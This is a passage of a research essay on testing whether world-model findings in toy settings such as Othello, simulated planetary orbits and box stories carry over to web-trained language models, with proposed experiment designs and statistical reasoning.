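The synthetic text's total share of the training data may not show how often each item appears. Wei and colleagues inserted each text a random number of times, from 0 to 256, so they could separate the effect of repetition from how easy the text is to remember. Models memorised a text better when the same number of copies appeared among 100 billion tokens than among 500 billion. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that additional web text can undo the effect of repetition.

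Chang and colleagues explain the effect of dilution differently. Each time their models were trained on an invented fact, its probability rose and then began to fall. If the fact appeared again soon enough, the gains accumulated. They suggest that a model never learns a fact if each gain disappears completely before the fact's next appearance. On this account, the model failed to learn the biographies because it kept forgetting them, not because its capacity was better used on other text.

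Forgetting and limited capacity are hard to separate as explanations because a rarer fact also has longer gaps between appearances. Wei and colleagues found that models can forget text inserted only early in training, so timing must matter to some extent, and Gu and colleagues' theory leaves it out. But both explanations could easily contribute.

The best way to write the synthetic data is also unclear. Gu and colleagues supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with short summaries that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. With the mixing ratio unchanged, the model learned up to 20 times as many birth dates. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that training on structured lists of facts improved answers less than training on varied documents. These results are compatible, since Gu and colleagues kept the full biographies and their paraphrases alongside the summaries. This suggests describing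 a simulated world in both compact notation and prose.

Raising the share of synthetic text doesn't always help. When half or all of the samples were fictional, Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw models memorise the documents word for word without first learning facts they could use elsewhere. This probably happened because the models saw a small dataset repeatedly. A simulator can avoid the problem by generating new games throughout training.

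### An experiment nobody seems to have run

A limited literature search found no study that mixes a game or another changing world into web text during pretraining and then probes the model for the world's state. *From Word to World* trained one model on up to five text environments together, which improved its predictions in most of them. Like mixtures of two Othello variants, however, this combined simulated worlds with each other rather than with web text.

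If a 70-million-parameter model trains on 1% Othello and 99% web text, and a probe finds no representation of the board, the Othello ratio may have been too low or the model too small. A model of that size learned nothing from error-free biographies that made up 20% of its training tokens. The probe's result therefore wouldn't show that a model can't form a world model amid the errors and gaps of web text.

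To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to vary the ratio, the size of the model and the text that accompanies the games:

| Accompanying text | How much there is to learn from it | Errors and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None |
| Random tokens | Almost nothing | Not applicable |
| Accurate synthetic text | About as much as from web text | None |
| Web text | A great deal | Many |

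A reasonable sweep would use models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and Othello ratios of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. Every mixed run would have 32 billion tokens. Each run would also need a matching model trained only on the same games, because 530,000 games may be too few to learn the board even without web text.

If the ratio or the model's size is the problem, a representation of the board should appear as either increases, and larger models should need a lower ratio. If the errors and gaps are the problem, the representation should appear alongside accurate synthetic text but not alongside web text at the same ratio, and a larger model shouldn't remove the difference. The random tokens isolate the effect of long gaps between games, because they interrupt the games as often as web text does but give the model almost nothing else to store.

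The accurate synthetic text is the hardest part to get right. If it were too easy, the model would have capacity to spare for Othello, and researchers would wrongly blame the messiness of web text for the difference in results. In Gu and colleagues' theory, the relevant property of the accompanying text is how much additional capacity reduces the model's error on it. Researchers could measure this by training several sizes of model on each kind of text alone. They could then adjust the synthetic text until its error falls about as fast as that of web text as models get larger, and even an approximate match would be much better than none.

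Researchers should test each model's predictions as well as probe its activations for the board state. If a model predicts illegal moves and the probe can't recover the board, the model hasn't learned the game, so the result isn't evidence about how a web-trained model represents something it has learned. It would be far more interesting if a model predicted moves as well as the network trained only on games, but the probe still couldn't recover the board. The model might rely on surface patterns, or it might store the board in a form that the probe misses because its activations hold so much else. A model trained on web text alone provides the baseline for the probe.

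Researchers should check that the model still handles ordinary text, as they should after fine-tuning. At a ratio of 0.3, Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model averaged 55.3% on five standard tests, down from 57.4%. Finding a board in the model only at high ratios would be weaker evidence about web-trained models, because the model may handle ordinary text less well and because few topics make up so much of the web.

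Computing time is the main obstacle. One run with 410 million parameters and 32 billion tokens took about 256 hours of computing on A100 GPUs, so testing six ratios with three seeds each would take about 4,600 hours for one model size and one kind of accompanying text. Researchers could start with one seed per setting and repeat only the runs near a threshold. Testing only the smallest model would be a poor way to save time, since a ratio that teaches it nothing may be more than enough for a larger one.

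Bordt and Pawelczyk's method could further reduce the compute needed. They ran ten experiments in one training run, and the model's accuracy on unrelated questions was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without the experiments. To check beforehand that the experiments wouldn't affect one another, they briefly continued training an existing model on each experiment's data and measured the outcomes of all ten. They found no significant interactions, but they advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. Several Othello variants in one run would probably interact, because networks reuse much of their representation of one variant's board for another. A board game, a set of boxes and an invented map would be a safer combination.

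## How can one test whether a toy finding carries over?

Researchers can learn how a model trained on a mixture of Othello and web text represents Othello by studying that model. To learn whether ordinary web-trained models represent the situations they read about, they have to examine those models. They should first write down what they expect to find and what would count against the claim that the toy finding carries over.

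Researchers can test whether a toy finding carries over by predicting the result of a specific experiment and stating what result would count against the claim. The claim "Web-trained models keep track of the world behind a story" is too vague to test this way, because researchers can count a successful probe as support and blame the probe if it fails. Suppose instead that the open model OLMo reads a story in which a coin ends up in a blue box, and researchers edit its activations so that a probe places the coin in the green box. They could predict that the model will then assign "green" a higher probability than "blue" in at least 70% of stories, compared with under 10% after a random edit of the same size. A figure below 40% could count against the claim, provided the model answers questions about unedited stories correctly.

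### The inductive-bias probe

A learner with only a few examples has to guess how to extend them, and the guesses it tends to make are its inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reasoned that a network that has learned a world should extend examples in the way that world allows. For a world with a limited number of states, their test works like this:

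1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of the state it leads to.
3. Ask this copy to label other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Check how often the copies give two sequences the same label.

Suppose a token moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so a copy should always give them the same label. "Right, right" ends at position 3, whose label is independent, so it should match the other two only half the time. If φ(*x*) is the state after sequence *x* and *m*(*x*) is the label a copy gives it, the two scores are

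same-state score = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)),

different-state score = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)),

both rescaled so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative.

The team applied the test to Othello networks with five architectures. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that read one token at a time, and the two Mamba designs are newer alternatives to the transformer. After pretraining, every network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99.2% of the time. Each cell below gives the result without pretraining, then with it. The last column is for a separate task, in which the networks learned to predict whether black or white had more discs.

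| Network | Same-state score | Different-state score | Accuracy on disc majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

Pretraining on Othello didn't make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't rely on the board when they learn something new, and suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves instead. The pretrained transformer's score for telling different boards apart was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't.

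This doesn't contradict the linear probes that read almost the whole board from Othello-GPT, because a network can represent the board without relying on it in a new task. But a network that ignored the order of moves could also give two openings the same label without knowing anything about flips. Openings that lead to the same board fill the same squares, so they contain the same moves in a different order. The team guarded against this by using 210 openings made from the same ten moves, but they also tested the shorter sequences within those openings, which often contain different moves. This may be why a transformer without pretraining scored so well.

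The different-state score also penalises a network for giving similar boards the same label, though a network that represents the board square by square might reasonably do so. Both scores depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer scored 0.58 and 0.85.

The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion. Pretraining cut the transformer's errors on disc majority from about 25% to 4%, so the transformer had learned something useful about the board. The paper reports that networks with better inductive-bias scores did better on this task and two similar ones, but it gives the correlations without their signs. The correlations with accuracy on the three tasks, recomputed from the published scores, are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with better scores tended to do worse. One RNN without pretraining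 accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the correlations are still negative without it, at −0.43 to −0.55. The Othello result is therefore weak evidence that the transformer did not learn a usable representation of the board from pretraining.

### Planets and the replies

In its best-known experiment, the team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its error in predicting a planet's next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position. The team then fine-tuned copies on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The copies generalized from these examples very differently from a reference learner given those quantities directly.

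They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The true law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. Applied to a reference learner's predictions, the same search found the true law every time.

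The reference learner had an advantage because it received the masses. A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the network couldn't infer it from the coordinates. The team partly corrected for this by adding two labelled points from every test system to the fine-tuning data. In another test, on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that mass no longer mattered, and the network still did badly.

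Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the data were encoded. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so nothing in the data indicated which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on a simpler dataset with continuous coordinates, and added noise to the inputs to make long predictions more stable.

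| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses. The Keplerian network made better predictions.

Their result doesn't settle the dispute. Every orbit in their dataset has the same central mass, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, and a probe might compute it from many networks that store the position. They also didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so the Newtonian network might fail it too. The Keplerian network may still have a world model, since the ellipse and the planet's place on it also determine the force. But the experiment does show that the form of a representation can depend on how much of the sequence the network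 sees, so a claim that the form carries over should specify how much that is.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) objects to this test because fine-tuning changes the network being measured. In its repeat of the orbital experiment, fine-tuning made the later layers discard speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. Linear probes on the unaltered network recovered the inverse-square law in unfamiliar systems with a correlation above 0.90, while tests that altered the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. Fine-tuning could also make a network look better than it was. In a simulated supernova, the fine-tuned network gave accurate results even though the original had failed to learn the dynamics.

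The test should depend on the claim. If researchers claim that a web-trained model represents a state, they should keep its weights frozen and use probes and interventions. If they claim that the model can apply its knowledge to a new task with few examples, they have to let it learn that task, and probing the frozen model can't replace this.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says he hopes that success on worlds researchers fully understand will justify more trust in models in settings where nobody knows the truth. His hope depends on results transferring from one world to another, which researchers can't test with only one world.

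### Do results in one setting predict results in another?

A toy result and a web result may agree by luck, so researchers need many pairs of results. Robotics researchers have collected such pairs to test their simulators. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy and had nine navigation programs follow the same routes in both, for a total of 810 runs. They then calculated the correlation

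*r* = Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*) / √(Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² × Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²),

where *s*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ are program *i*'s success rates in simulation and reality, and *s̄* and *t̄* are the averages.

With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation was only 0.18. Nearly every program succeeded in simulation, partly because simulated robots could slide along walls they hit, whereas the real robot stopped. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings. The best one turned off sliding and raised the correlation to 0.844.

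This combination also had no random error in the robot's movements, although real robots make such errors. The team suspects that its model of these errors was inaccurate. Adding a realistic feature can therefore make a simulator less useful if the details are wrong, and the same risk applies to adding errors or gaps to Othello records.

The 0.844 figure is probably too high, because the team chose the settings using the same nine programs. Even without that problem, nine points would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97.

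Later work has found both strong and moderate correlations between simulated and real results. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found that simulations predicted real results better when their conditions, including the number of demonstrations, matched the real ones. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, but its results for opening and closing things are less certain. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general manipulation and 0.74 across all tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the ordinary correlation is unstable when programs have similar real success rates, and recommends also checking whether the simulator ranks the programs correctly.

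Something similar can work for language models. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested 21 small architectures on six synthetic tasks, such as recalling pairs of tokens, copying selected tokens and compressing a sequence into one token. They also trained over 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Higher average accuracy on the synthetic tasks went with lower perplexity on ordinary text among successive versions of one architecture, Hyena.

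The relationship was noisier across types of architecture. Accuracy on the memorisation task didn't predict perplexity at all, perhaps because the architectures scored almost the same on it. The ranking of language models also changed when they read text as bytes instead of longer tokens. So a set of toy tasks that predicts performance well for one family of models and one kind of token may predict it poorly for others.

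### Why predicting performance isn't enough

Scores can correlate highly even when different mechanisms produce them. In *X2Real*, one program put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but did so "in different ways". The Keplerian and Newtonian networks both predicted orbits but represented different things.

Model size can create a misleading correlation too. If larger models are better at both Othello and questions about stories, the two scores will rise together even if the models use unrelated mechanisms for the two tasks. Researchers should compare models of the same size or control for size.

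To test whether a mechanism carries over from small networks to a web-trained model, researchers have to measure it in both. They could build twelve small worlds, such as boxes, card games and maps, and train a small network on each. They would measure how well edits to the represented state change each network's predictions, then repeat the measurement in a web-trained model that reads descriptions of the same worlds. If mechanisms carry over, edits should work well in the web-trained model for the same worlds where they work well in the small networks. Twelve worlds would give only a rough estimate, since a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of measurements would have a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.9.

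### Replication in models with open training data

The most direct check is to look for the toy finding in a web-trained model. EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo are especially useful because their developers released both the training data and copies of the models saved throughout training.

Researchers can search the training data for their test passages to rule out simple memorisation. They can also count how often a fact or type of event appears and check whether the model represents common ones better. They can use the copies of the model saved during training to test whether it learns to represent a state because this improves its predictions. If so, the representation should appear at about the same time as the model gets better at predicting words that depend on the state. Such a match is only suggestive, since many abilities improve together during training.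 Repeating the analysis in both model families shows whether a result depends on one developer's choices.

Open data don't provide state labels or the best possible prediction for the next word. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases. Testing causal claims about the data still requires retraining the model.

Simulated stories come with labels, but they may be tidier than the stories a web-trained model learned from. To check whether this matters, researchers can have several people label the locations of objects in a few hundred ordinary stories, then test whether a probe trained on simulated stories also works on those.

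### A staged experiment

Researchers can also make a clean game more like web text in stages, adding features of web text one at a time and then together. Suppose they start with Othello and add three features: one hidden move per game, one misprint per game, and template sentences instead of move tokens. They train every network on the same underlying games, with five random seeds for each kind of data.

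As the main measure, they edit the network's representation of the board and calculate how much of the gap this closes between the original prediction and the one the simulator gives for the edited board. Probe accuracy would be harder to compare, because hiding a move lowers the highest accuracy a probe can reach. The scores in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Stage | Training data | Runs | Share of the gap closed |
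|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean games | 5 | 95% |
| 2 | Hidden move | 5 | 90% |
| 2 | Misprint | 5 | 91% |
| 2 | Sentences | 5 | 93% |
| 3 | Hidden move and misprint | 5 | 55% |
| 3 | Hidden move and sentences | 5 | 87% |
| 3 | Misprint and sentences | 5 | 88% |
| 4 | All three | 5 | to be predicted |

A researcher who stopped after the second stage would conclude that none of the features matters much. Hiding a move costs five points and a misprint costs four, so the two together should leave 86%. The actual figure is 55%. The difference is the interaction:

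55 − 90 − 91 + 95 = −31 points.

Such an interaction is plausible because misprints and hidden moves make each other harder to deal with. After Black plays C5 and White replies C4, Black has five legal moves. If a misprint replaces Black's next move with a random wrong token, the result is illegal 93% of the time, so a network that tracks the board can recognise the error immediately. If the record also hides White's reply, 11 moves could be legal, and the network can immediately recognise only 83% of misprints as illegal.

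The fourth stage lets researchers test their own ability to extrapolate. If the three features interact only in pairs, the score for all three together should be

55 + 87 + 88 − 90 − 91 − 93 + 95 = 51%.

Researchers should write down their prediction for the last five networks before training them. If the prediction is badly wrong, they have little reason to trust a further extrapolation from the simulator to the web.

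The whole design takes 40 runs, half of which use sentences. If a sentence takes ten tokens, each of those runs needs about ten times as much compute as a run on move tokens, so the total is equivalent to 20 + 20 × 10 = 220 runs on move tokens. Using only one hidden move and one misprint also keeps the ideal observer manageable. With ten possible hidden moves and 3,540 possible misprints, a full game has about 35,000 histories to consider.

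Five seeds are enough to find a large interaction but not a small one. An interaction combines four averages, so if scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, its standard error is

√(4 × 4² / 5) ≈ 3.6 points.

That gives a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. Halving the margin would take 20 seeds, or 160 runs. A sensible compromise is to do all 40 runs first, then add seeds only for pairs whose interaction is still uncertain, by a rule chosen in advance.

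### The final test on a web-trained model

The last step is a preregistered test, in which researchers publish their prediction and method of analysis before collecting results. The prediction has to follow from the staged experiment. If edits still work well in networks trained with all three features, researchers can predict that edits will also work in a web-trained model. If edits work badly in those networks, researchers should predict that they will fail in the web-trained model, and success there would count against the toy finding.

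Researchers have to choose which layers to edit and how strongly, and trying many options on the test model would make success too easy. They can make these choices on Pythia and then run the test once on OLMo. With 400 new stories about coins and boxes, the share in which an edit works would have a 95% margin of at most about 5 percentage points. Assuming the staged results predict success, they could register these interpretations:

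| Result in OLMo | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 90% of questions about unedited stories answered correctly | Inconclusive, because the model can't do the task well enough |
| Edits work in at least 70% of stories and random edits in under 10% | Supports the claim |
| Edits work in under 40% of stories | Counts against the claim |
| Anything else | Undecided |

The third result would count against the claim only if researchers had reason to trust the method, so they should also run the same procedure on the toy networks trained with sentences, where the simulator can confirm that edits have the right effect, and on untrained networks, where edits should fail. They should register a second prediction for the ordinary stories that people have labelled. If edits work on the simulated stories but not on the ordinary ones, the finding has carried over to a web-trained model but not to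 the kind of text it was trained on.
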